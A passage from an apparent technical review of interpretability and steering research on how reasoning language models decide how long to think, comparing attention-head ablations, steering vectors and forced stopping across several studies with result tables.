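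The later check gave different results. The Qwen chat model wrote 108 fewer tokens when scaled towards easier. When scaled towards harder, it wrote 36 more than in the control, which used heads of similar size. Llama wrote 267 more tokens when scaled towards harder. The results for both models fit account A. The R1 distillation, the one reasoning model, wrote less than in the control in both directions, by 49 tokens when scaled towards easier and 101 when scaled towards harder.

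The difficulty heads' position in the last layer is another reason to doubt that they set the length. The last layer's output at each token is used only to score the next token, so no other layer reads it, at that token or any later one. These heads can affect which words the model writes, including whether it stops, but they can't give an estimate of difficulty to the middle layers, where Sun and colleagues found the heads tied to short thinking. If account A is right, those middle layers must get the estimate from earlier in the network. The method is unlikely to find that source, because the probe reads the end of the network and favours heads that write close to it.

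Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *I2B-LPO*, used the same scoring method for another purpose. They developed a form of reinforcement learning that makes a model branch into several different solutions where it is unsure of the next word. A small separate network supplies a vector that pushes each branch in a different direction. When they fed this vector into the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, problems rated 9 and 3 produced clearly different patterns in the heads of the last four layers. When they added it to the input instead, the differences faded in the deeper layers.

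Deng and colleagues did not edit or scale any of these heads, and they report length only for the fully trained models. After their training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,080 tokens per response on MATH500 with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 661 tokens and 54.4% after standard GRPO. The training changed the whole network, so we can't tell from these numbers what the difficulty heads contribute.

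### Removing heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied which heads become important when developers train an ordinary model to reason. They traced which heads and MLPs most affected the output on contest problems, before and after training, and called a head emergent if it mattered only afterwards. To test whether a trained model needs such heads, they set the output of 5 to 10 of them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to heads that mattered only in the original model and to heads that matter for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The table gives percent accuracy for two R1 distillations. The AMC is an easier contest than the AIME.

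| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | original model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | original model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
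| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered all four scores, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that these heads matter for reasoning. But removing the original model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more, and removing the emergent heads changed the AIME 2024 score by one problem out of 30. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score by at least 10 points, but two runs of the same model can easily differ by that much on 30 problems.

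The results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the models thought for longer or shorter without the heads. The study found the heads by comparing the trained model's typical opening, a casual remark that it has a problem to solve, with the original model's more formal one. Some emergent heads may therefore mainly produce the conversational style, which also separated long from short chains in the ThinkEdit examples.

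Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which users can switch between thinking and answering directly. They found no heads that mattered only when thinking was on. Many more heads became active when it was off. Setting some of those to zero raised the no-thinking score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 36.6%, a gain of two problems, but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%. This suggests that, at least in this model, the thinking mode doesn't depend on a dedicated group of heads that an experimenter could turn up or down.

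The choice of zero matters in all these experiments because a head's output has an average part, which is the same for most questions, and a part that varies with the question. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with its average and so removes only the part that varies. Suppose a head writes 5.2 units along some direction for hard questions and 4.8 for easy ones. Setting it to zero changes the activations by about 5 units, which may give later layers inputs they never received in training, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Replacing the output with 5 changes it by only 0.2 and removes only the information that distinguishes hard questions from easy ones.

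Park and colleagues tried mean ablation in a pilot on the smaller distilled model. Replacing five emergent heads with their averages lowered its AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did replacing five heads from the original model. They concluded that mean ablation didn't separate the groups well, partly because contest problems vary too much to give a meaningful average, and used zeros instead. They interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when it loses them completely. However, the pilot result may be correct, and the emergent heads may carry no more useful information about each question than the others do. The smaller model's scores of 0% after the TriviaQA heads were removed show how severe zeroing heads can be.

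The same question applies to ThinkEdit, which sets one component of each selected head to zero. Because Sun and colleagues chose heads with a large average along v, the edit removes that average as well as any variation between questions. Setting the component to its average over ordinary responses would remove only the variation. If the gains on GSM8K disappeared with this change, they would have come from a constant push towards longer, more conversational thinking, and the heads would not need to encode how much thinking a particular question requires.

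## Adding vectors taken from long and short answers

Sun and colleagues built their length direction from long and short answers to different questions, so it may also reflect difficulty. Several other groups also build directions from what models write instead of from difficulty labels, but most avoid this problem by comparing two texts about the same question. The difference between the two texts varies by study, as does what the resulting vector can change besides length.

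### Predicting how many tokens are left

Merzouk and colleagues took their steering direction from a linear probe that predicts how many tokens remain in an answer. For a 200-token answer, the correct prediction is 199 after the first token and 0 after the last. The probe reads the activations of all layers at once and was trained on every token of every answer. On GSM8K answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its predictions were off by 34.5 tokens on average, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median.

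To test where this accuracy comes from, the researchers trained an identical probe after shuffling the counts among the tokens of each answer. This probe could still learn that one answer was longer than another, but not how far along a given token was. It missed by 67.6 tokens, hardly better than the median. Nearly all of the original probe's advantage therefore comes from tracking progress through an answer, and very little from predicting how long an answer the question needs. Adding the direction should make the model's activations resemble those near the start of an answer, and subtracting it should make them resemble those near the end. This is closer to account C, where the state of the work determines when the model stops, than to a plan made before writing.

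Merzouk and colleagues also tested probes on tasks such as counting from 0 to 300, where length varies a lot but difficulty hardly does. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median guess in 10 of 18 tests on counting tasks, so some of them can predict length when difficulty can't explain it. The Llama probe trained on GSM8K, which supplied the steering direction, was not one of them. Its error on counting up was 131 tokens, compared with 118 for the median guess. Its direction may therefore track progress through grade-school math solutions rather than length in general.

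### Steering with the remaining-length direction

The probe's weights for each layer form a separate direction. Merzouk and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1 and added it at every position, one layer at a time, at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the network's 32. They ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems at each strength, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The table gives the results for layer 24.

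| Strength | Average tokens | Answers at the limit | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 111 | 0.0% | 0.57 |
| −8 | 155 | 0.0% | 0.31 |
| −4 | 213 | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 227 | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 240 | 0.7% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 283 | 2.1% | 0.26 |
| 12 | 741 | 58.0% | 0.33 |

The last column measures text quality as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the unsteered model gives to each token of the steered text, so higher values mean less likely text. A value of 0.18 corresponds to a typical probability of 84%, and 0.31 to 73%. Between −8 and 8, length rises steadily and the text remains fairly ordinary. Some of the increase at 8 comes from the extra 1.6% of answers that reached the limit without finishing, which would add about 13 tokens to the average, out of a total increase of 56.

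The two quality checks catch different failures. At layer 8 with a strength of 12, every answer ran to the length limit, but the surprise was only 0.24, presumably because repeated text is easy to predict. At the same layer with a strength of −8, answers averaged 22 tokens and the surprise was 3.36, which means a typical token probability of about 3%, so the text was probably nonsense. Neither check would catch a fluent answer that skips a necessary step. Merzouk and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under steering, so we don't know whether the 155-token answers were still correct.

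The other layers gave much worse results. At layer 16, a strength of 4 made 67% of answers reach the limit. At layer 8, the same strength made answers shorter instead of longer. Only −4 worked as intended at these two layers without badly damaging the text. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to 8 after seeing all the results, so the smooth trend is the best of three attempts. Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model, so these results concern when a whole answer ends.

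### Fast and slow answers to the same question

The first word of a chain of thought can predict its length. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined the chains that the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation wrote for MATH500. The 100 shortest averaged 263 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright". When they forced every chain to start with "To", responses became 5.4 times shorter on average across four test sets, and the model kept only 60% of its original accuracy.

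They used these two ways of thinking to collect a fast and a slow response to each of 7,500 MATH training problems, and kept about 6,000 pairs in which both answers were right. To make the lengths similar, they kept the first two paragraphs of each fast response and cut the slow one at the paragraph break that brought it closest to that length.

In one pair, the problem is to find the greatest integer x for which |6x² − 47x + 15| is prime. The fast excerpt starts factoring at once, looking for two numbers that multiply to 90 and add to −47. The slow excerpt, which is about the same length, restates the problem, defines a prime number and starts to discuss whether factoring might help.

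Cutting the responses removes unwanted differences between them. In complete chains, the slow text would be much longer, so the vector could encode the position of the last token instead of the style. Complete chains also end with signs that the thinking is over, and a vector that encoded these signs might make the model stop early when added at every token. Using only the first word would avoid both problems but would capture little beyond the difference between "To" and "Okay". After the cut, both texts concern the same question, are about equally long and come from responses with the right answer, but the fast excerpt has usually got further into the solution.

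Lin and colleagues compared these choices on the 7-billion-parameter model using GPQA, where unsteered responses averaged 6,189 tokens. At one strength, the average fell to 3,712 with the vector from the ends of the excerpts, 4,872 with the vector from the first word, and 5,326 with the vector from complete chains. The vector from complete chains had the weakest effect on length. The feared early stopping isn't visible in these averages.

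For each layer, they subtracted one excerpt's activation at the last token from the other's, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. They added this vector at every token of the response in a block of late layers, such as layers 19 to 27 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They used strengths from 16 (fastest thinking) to −6 (slowest). Each cell below gives the results at strength 16, at 0 (no steering), and at −4.

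| Model | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,411 / 3,404 / 4,194 | 81.1 / 92.9 / 94.1 | 6,233 / 12,451 / 15,145 | 41.7 / 52.5 / 55.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 721 / 2,947 / 4,199 | 74.3 / 94.2 / 95.8 | 1,784 / 10,680 / 14,255 | 21.7 / 69.2 / 73.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 3,444 / 4,305 / 4,704 | 96.6 / 97.4 / 97.4 | 11,300 / 13,627 / 15,192 | 71.2 / 76.7 / 78.7 |
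| Qwen3-8B | 4,384 / 5,456 / 5,878 | 95.8 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 12,840 / 14,754 / 15,910 | 73.3 / 75.0 / 75.4 |

Length changed in the intended direction in every model, but by very different amounts. On MATH500, a strength of 16 removed 76% of the larger distillation's tokens but only 20% of QwQ-32B's. Faster thinking usually lowered accuracy, and slower thinking raised it slightly. The gains on AIME could be due to chance, because each score again comes from 240 attempts, and the larger distillation's score fell to 68.2% at a strength of −2 before rising to 73.8% at −4. The same model's 1.6-point gain on MATH500 is less likely to be due to chance because it comes from 4,000 attempts.

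Two comparisons suggest that the vector does more than change when the model stops thinking. In the first, the researchers let unsteered models think for as many tokens as the steered ones had used on the same question, then forced an answer. The steered responses were 8 to 11 points more accurate on average. In the second, they lengthened the thinking by appending "Wait" to finished responses and letting the model continue. Doing this three times added 5,285 tokens on average for the 7-billion-parameter model and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, while steering at −4 added 1,607 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

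### Verbose and concise chains

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, compared finished chains of thought for 50 questions. Each question had a verbose chain written by the reasoning model itself and a concise one written by GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI chat model, which they had asked to use mostly mathematics and little English. They fed each question and chain into the reasoning model and read the activation at the last token in one layer. They then subtracted each verbose chain's activation from the concise one's and averaged the differences.

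Both texts here have reached an answer but differ in length, whereas Lin and colleagues' excerpts match in length but differ in progress. In one pair, on adding three polynomials, the verbose chain has 603 tokens and the concise one 251. The texts also have different authors, so the vector may partly represent GPT-4o's phrasing and formatting, or text that the reasoning model wouldn't normally produce.

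Two tests suggest that the vector does not depend much on the questions used to compute it. The vectors from the easy GSM8K problems and the harder MATH500 problems had a cosine similarity of 0.92. With the GSM8K vector, the 7-billion-parameter distillation averaged 1,631 tokens on MATH500, close to the 1,543 it averaged with the MATH500 vector. If the direction mainly encoded question difficulty, there would be no obvious reason for the two sets to give such similar vectors. However, each difference compares two texts about the same question, so most question features cancel anyway.

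The researchers calculated the steering strength from a limit on how much the vector may change the next-token probabilities. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart, and they set the limit, ε, at 0.001. Their proof uses the fact that the divergence is at most a quarter of the squared size of the change in the logits. If a vector changes the logits by a per unit of strength, the limit therefore holds as long as

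strength ≤ 2√ε / a

apart from a correction for the network's not responding in exact proportion to the vector.

This allows only tiny changes at any one token. With ε = 0.001, the whole list of logits can change by at most 0.063, so no token's odds relative to another can change by more than about 9%. If the end-of-thinking token became 9% more likely at every step, chains would shrink by roughly 8%, but the measured reductions were 34% to 67%. Either the effect builds up across tokens, which the formula leaves out, or the strengths used go beyond the limit. Build-up is plausible because the vector acts on every generated token, and each token influences later ones.

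The table gives average tokens and percent accuracy before and after steering.

| Model | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.8 → 89.0 | 1,080 → 536 | 88.6 → 88.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.2 → 89.2 | 2,610 → 850 | 89.1 → 89.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 4,508 → 2,222 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 1,530 → 830 | 96.5 → 96.4 |

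On one MATH500 problem, QwQ-32B had to find two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288. Without steering, it found 16 and 18, then kept confirming them by other methods, using 1,761 tokens in total. With steering, it found the same numbers, checked them by multiplying, tried one other method and finished after 788 tokens.

Azizi and colleagues' results look much better than Lin and colleagues' for the same 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500. Azizi and colleagues report 61% shorter responses with no loss of accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues, at a strength of 16, shortened responses by 59% and lost 11.8 points. But Lin and colleagues' unsteered baseline averaged 3,404 tokens with 92.9% accuracy, while Azizi and colleagues' averaged 3,984 tokens with 88.8%. The longer, less accurate baseline may contain more chains that never finish. For example, if the 4-point accuracy gap came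 from chains that ran to 16,000 tokens, those chains would add over 500 tokens to the average.

Azizi and colleagues say that the long outputs came mostly from chains that exceeded the token budget or kept switching approach, and that QwQ-32B was particularly prone to this. Steering that stops such chains would save many tokens and recover some answers, which could hide a loss of accuracy on the other questions. The accuracies are also uncertain, because the difference between two runs of 500 questions at 89% accuracy has a standard error of up to 2 points.

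### Asking for a long or a short answer

In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made two prompts from each GSM8K question by appending a request for either a long or a short chain of thought. They kept only the questions where the request clearly changed the length. The vector is the average activation at the last prompt token with the long request minus the average with the short one. As with the pre-allocation vector, the model hasn't written anything yet at that point, but here the two prompts differ only in the request.

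From the middle layers on, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction for every question. To shorten answers, the researchers subtracted the vector, trying strengths from −0.1 to −1 on blocks of consecutive layers. Weak steering barely changed the length, and strong steering made the model repeat itself. They settled on 5 to 15 layers, depending on the model, and strengths between −0.1 and −0.5.

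They used the steered answers as training data, and the main accuracy and length tables describe the models after training. The way they selected the data gives some indirect evidence about steering. In one version, they kept a question only if the model's final answer was the same at every strength. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, 5,655 of 6,838 questions passed, and the shared answer was almost always correct, so at least about 83% of answers were right at each strength. For the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 517 questions (8%) passed. Without steering, that model gets about 79% of GSM8K test questions right. If steering hadn't affected its accuracy, four independent attempts would all be right on at least 39% of questions, so some of the strengths probably reduced its accuracy a lot.

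Du and colleagues then trained each model on its own shortened answers, starting with mildly shortened ones and gradually adding shorter ones. Training reduced the R1 distillation's average answer length across four mathematics sets from 6,564 to 5,487 tokens, while its accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.3%. Training only on the shortest answers saved more tokens but lowered accuracy substantially. These results show that steered answers can be useful training material, but they don't measure how adding the vector affects a reasoning model's accuracy.

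### Replacing an expected check with the next step

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) targets a narrower part of the chain, the moments when the model is about to express doubt about its work. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that translate between activations and text. One model writes a description of an activation, including a prediction of what comes next, and the other rebuilds an activation from the description.

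Vitenko took one chain that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph opened with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, he replaced the last part of the activation's description, which predicts the next words, with a fixed sentence saying that the solution continues. He rebuilt the activation once from the original description and once from the edited one, then subtracted one result from the other. The steering direction is the average of these differences, scaled to length 1, so it contrasts checking with continuing at the same points in the chain.

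The method adds the direction at one layer, only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. The added vector has the same norm as the activation, which is a large change. On the full GSM8K test, the method cut output length by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH500, it cut output length by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. With adjustments for each model, it also cut token use by 30% to 35% on MATH problems in larger Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size.

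Many of the checks that steering removes are unnecessary. In 1,000 chains from the small model, about 43% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt began when the model would already have given the right answer, and 97% of those checks left the answer unchanged. Other checks are useful. At one of the 35 breaks used to build the direction, the model was right to doubt its work, because it had just calculated an area of 624 where the problem said 288. Vitenko reports that a fixed direction did not separate necessary checks from unneeded ones, which is consistent with the larger losses on hard problems. The autoencoder is also less reliable on reasoning text, where it explained 30% of the variance in activations, compared with 63% on web and chat text. At full strength, the small model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems, so some of the losses there may come from steering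 disrupting the model, not from missing checks.

### The methods compared

The table gives one result per method, from MATH500 or the closest available set. Length changes are percentages of the unsteered average, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Source | What the contrast varies | Where it is added | Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk and colleagues | tokens remaining in the answer | layer 24, every token | Llama 3.1 8B (GSM8K) | −32% to +25% | not measured |
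| Lin and colleagues | speed and wording, at equal text length | layers 19–27, every response token | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −18% (strength 4); +23% (strength −4) | −1.5; +1.2 |
| Azizi and colleagues | wording, author and total length of finished chains | layer 21, every generated token | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −61% | +0.2 |
| Du and colleagues | instruction to write more or less | 15 layers, to make training data | 7B R1 distillation, after training | −34% | −0.3 |
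| Vitenko | checking or continuing | layer 20, paragraph breaks | Qwen3-1.7B | −31% | −3.05 |

The rows aren't a ranking, since the baselines, token limits and models differ. The steering strengths aren't comparable either, because Lin and colleagues multiply a vector of length 1 by 4 in nine layers, while Azizi and colleagues multiply a raw average difference by 0.275 in one layer.

### Length changes while the question stays the same

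Every steering experiment here changes how much a model writes without changing the question. The results from Lin and colleagues and from Azizi and colleagues are the clearest for reasoning models, because each of their contrasts also compares two texts about the same question. The topic, number of conditions and wording of the problem are the same in both texts, so they largely cancel out. The difference in means between hard and easy questions still includes the effects of all these features.

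The steering also starts only once the model is writing. Activations at later tokens can't affect those at earlier ones, so the activations at the question's tokens are unchanged. Any estimate of difficulty stored there was the same in the steered and unsteered runs, yet the length changed by more than half in some cases. Such an estimate therefore can't determine the length by itself. This is consistent with account A if the vector acts directly on the length signal.

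The model's estimate of difficulty may also change as it writes. Slow excerpts contain hesitations, and a model that reads its own "Hmm" may come to treat the problem as harder. The difference between a slow and a fast excerpt could then include a difference in perceived difficulty, even though the question is identical. In the toy case with the activation (d, l), subtracting the fast activation from the slow one might give (1, 2) instead of (0, 2). Even a vector with no difficulty component could change the estimate indirectly, by changing the text the model goes on to read. Running a difficulty probe on steered and unsteered chains at matched points in the solution would test for both effects.

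In Lin and colleagues' averages, much of the link between difficulty and length remains after steering. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter distillation wrote 3.7 times as many tokens for AIME 2024 as for MATH500. At the fastest setting it wrote 4.4 times as many, although both averages had fallen by at least half. The ratio also rose slightly in QwQ-32B, from 3.2 to 3.3, and in Qwen3-8B, from 2.7 to 2.9. It fell only in the 32-billion-parameter distillation, from 3.6 to 2.5, and that model's AIME accuracy had dropped to 21.7%. The vector therefore seems to work roughly like a multiplier on the length of every chain, as it would if it shortened each step while the number of steps still depended on the problem. A constant increase in the odds of the end-of-thinking token could produce a similar pattern, so the ratios can't distinguish between these two explanations.

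## Interventions while the model is already thinking

Reasoning models often state their answer long before they stop thinking. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted the answer proposals in chains of thought from three 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen3, Olmo 3 and an R1 distillation. An answer proposal is a sentence that gives an answer at a point where the model could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of the chains, every proposal gave the same answer, yet the models made about 5 to 9 proposals on average in these chains.

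A model that either stops or checks again after each proposed answer can have a typical thinking length without planning one. Suppose it needs 3,000 tokens to reach its first answer, each further check takes 500 tokens, and it has a 1/8 chance of stopping after each proposal. On average, it will make 8 proposals and write 3,000 + 7 × 500 = 6,500 tokens. If the chance of stopping rises to 1/4, the averages fall to 4 proposals and 4,500 tokens.

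Repeated proposals don't seem to be the main reason why hard problems take longer. In chains with a single answer, the distillation made 6.2 proposals on GSM8K and 4.7 on the much harder AIME 2026. Qwen3 made 7.0 and 8.7, and Olmo 8.6 and 9.7. Liu and colleagues found that the same distillation writes over ten times as much on AIME 2024 as on GSM8K. Most of the extra text must therefore come before the first proposal or in longer stretches between proposals.

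### A direction for confidence

Cheng and colleagues studied why a model stops at one proposal and continues after another. After each proposal, they appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and computed the model's stated confidence as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They then took 100 proposals with confidence above the median and 100 below it, and averaged the activations at the last appended token within each group. The confidence direction is the high-confidence average minus the low-confidence average.

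They also built a commitment direction, the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones. They added each direction at the last token of a proposal and measured the chance that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But", which usually opens a recheck. Adding the confidence direction lowered this chance by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting it raised the chance by 36 to 42 points. The commitment direction had effects of similar overall size but hardly changed stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where the confidence direction worked best.

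At least two different directions can therefore affect whether a model stops thinking. In Olmo, the commitment direction raises the logit of the first piece of the end-of-thinking token more than any other, so it may act on the stop signal directly, as the pre-allocation vector seems to. The confidence direction raises the logits of words such as "flawless", which suggests it affects stopping less directly.

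Confidence tends to rise during a chain, so the direction might only reflect how far along the model is. To check this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on rechecking words, so position can explain only a small part of it.

It is less clear that unsteered models use this direction to decide when to stop. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each proposal's activation lay along it. The rank correlation between this measure and whether the model stopped at that proposal was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, but zero in the distilled model, even though steering worked well in that model. The models also sometimes stop without confidence, saying they have already spent a lot of time and will settle for their current answer.

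### Steering from an answer onwards

In a longer test, Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from an answer proposal and steered every token that followed. When the models continued from a proposal in the middle of a chain, steering towards confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed 4.2 later proposals. Steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. The change in length was about 320 tokens for each proposal removed and 530 for each one added.

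Accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers chose each model's steering strength partly because it kept accuracy stable in these same results. The average also combines two opposing effects. When Olmo had proposed a wrong answer to a question that it got right in another attempt, it corrected itself 16% of the time without steering and 11% with steering towards confidence. When it had proposed a right answer to a question that it got wrong in another attempt, it changed to a wrong one 7% of the time without steering and 4% with it.

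In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come, so Cheng and colleagues also tried steering with a small strength of 0.1, either from the first generated token or only after 5,000 tokens. The table gives average changes over five test sets, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
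|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

The largest loss was Olmo's on AIME 2026, where immediate steering lowered its score from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought the score back to 79.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where it should reconsider. The evidence for this is thin, because AIME 2026 has only 30 problems and each model tried them four times. Olmo's three scores are therefore 97, 91 and 95 correct attempts out of 120, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 5 points from chance alone. The distilled model did worse with delayed steering (58.3%) than with immediate steering (60.8%) or none (63.3%).

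Waiting reduces the saving because many chains end before 5,000 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU where Qwen3 averages 3,904 tokens, the saving fell from 6% to 1%.

### From behaviour to length

Confidence steering may change length by changing how often the model goes back over its work. Venhoff and colleagues steered such behaviours one at a time in three R1 distillations with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They wrote 500 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had GPT-4o label the parts of each chain where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. The vector for a behaviour is the average activation over its labelled passages, including the token just before each one, minus the overall average. They scaled it to the size of a typical activation and added or subtracted it in one layer.

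On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty raised the share of tokens that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. Steering effort could lengthen reasoning by making the model doubt its work more often, with each doubt adding tokens. These results support the first of those steps.

Venhoff and colleagues' results don't establish that more backtracking makes responses longer, because they stopped every response at 1,000 tokens and measured shares, not lengths. Backtracking could rise from 100 tokens to 300, tripling its share, while the response stayed at 1,000. Cheng and colleagues' results are better evidence, since the number of later proposals and the length of the response rose and fell together. Vitenko's method also shortened chains by replacing checks with the next step of the solution.

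### Re-estimating difficulty at every step

Each of these steering methods adds the same vector whatever state the problem is in. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead base the intervention on a difficulty estimate that they update at every paragraph break in the chain. They argue that difficulty changes during thinking, because a good step makes the rest of a problem easier and a wrong turn can make it harder. When they asked models to rate their progress on level 5 MATH problems after each step, from 1 (almost solved) to 3 (missing a key insight), the average rating fell as the chains progressed.

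To control the model, however, they use a linear probe that predicts the number of tokens left before the end-of-thinking token, r. They convert this count into a score between 0 and 1:

d = (ln(1 + r) − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + r) in the training data, which comes from 600 MATH problems. If r runs from 0 to 16,000, a step with 8,000 tokens left scores 0.93, one with 1,000 left scores 0.71, and one with 100 left scores 0.48.

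The quantity d, which Tu and colleagues call difficulty, measures remaining length, like the probe that Merzouk and colleagues trained on whole answers. So although the DyCon probe fits well, explaining about 80% of the variance, this is little evidence that it captures difficulty in the ordinary sense.

The method uses d to discourage words such as "Wait". It first computes m, the amount by which such a word's logit exceeds the average logit of all tokens. It then subtracts (1 − d) × m from the word's logit when d is below a fixed threshold, and (1 − d) × √m when d is above it. Suppose m is 16. At d = 0.2, below the threshold, the method subtracts 12.8, which divides the word's odds by about 360,000 and effectively bans it. At d = 0.9, above the threshold, it subtracts only 0.4, which divides the odds by 1.5. The method doesn't change the end-of-thinking token's logit, but the model reaches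 that token sooner because it can't easily start another check.

The table gives average tokens and percent accuracy without and with the method.

| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,214 → 880 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 3,955 → 3,216 | 92.0 → 92.0 | 13,008 → 10,906 | 50.0 → 53.3 |
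| Qwen3-4B | 1,494 → 1,098 | 95.9 → 95.7 | 6,749 → 6,092 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 21,493 → 18,867 | 83.3 → 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,693 → 1,166 | 96.3 → 96.3 | 4,962 → 3,645 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 12,746 → 10,536 | 76.7 → 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,505 → 995 | 96.8 → 96.8 | 4,267 → 3,345 | 96.0 → 95.8 | 13,364 → 12,794 | 73.3 → 73.3 |

The method shortened the model's reasoning more on easy problems (27% to 34% on GSM8K) than on hard ones (4% to 17% on AIME 2024), so the ratio of hard to easy reasoning lengths grew. Accuracy barely changed. For Qwen3-14B, Tu and colleagues found identical accuracy with and without the method on all six mathematics sets they tested, which is surprising because two ordinary runs of the same model usually differ on a few questions.

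Tu and colleagues tested whether the changing estimate matters by replacing it with a constant in the 7-billion-parameter distillation. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. But the constant version also used fewer thinking tokens, 7,738 against 10,906, so it may have done worse only because it suppressed the words more strongly overall. A fair comparison would choose the constant so that both versions use about the same number of tokens.

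### When the stop token doesn't stop the reasoning

Many methods try to shorten thinking by inserting the end-of-thinking token, ‹/think›. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied what four models do after the token is inserted. The paper used two existing methods to choose the stopping point. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and ends the thinking if the model is confident in that answer. DynaSoR prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and ends the thinking when the answers agree.

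Sometimes the models kept reasoning in the part meant for the answer and then wrote a second end-of-thinking token. Averaged over five test sets, this happened in 16% of responses with DEER and 28% with DynaSoR for the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation. For QwQ-32B, the rates were 34% with DEER and 23% with DynaSoR. For Qwen3-14B and the smallest distillation, they were below 3%. It never happened when a model had written the first end-of-thinking token itself.

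The text between the two tokens looks like an ordinary chain of thought. It contains words such as "Wait", which are almost absent after the second token, and it often ends with a boxed final answer. In the 14-billion-parameter distillation, its length correlated (0.67) with the number of thinking tokens the forced ending removed. When the forced ending removed over 90% of the chain on MATH500, about 40% of responses resumed reasoning.

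Counting thinking tokens can therefore greatly overstate how much reasoning a forced ending saves. The table gives Koh and colleagues' average token counts, and the totals are sums of those averages.

| Model | Stopping method | Thinking | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | none | 4,868 | 636 | 5,504 |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 2,707 | 2,282 | 4,989 |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 2,092 | 2,055 | 4,147 |
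| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 4,156 | 547 | 4,703 |
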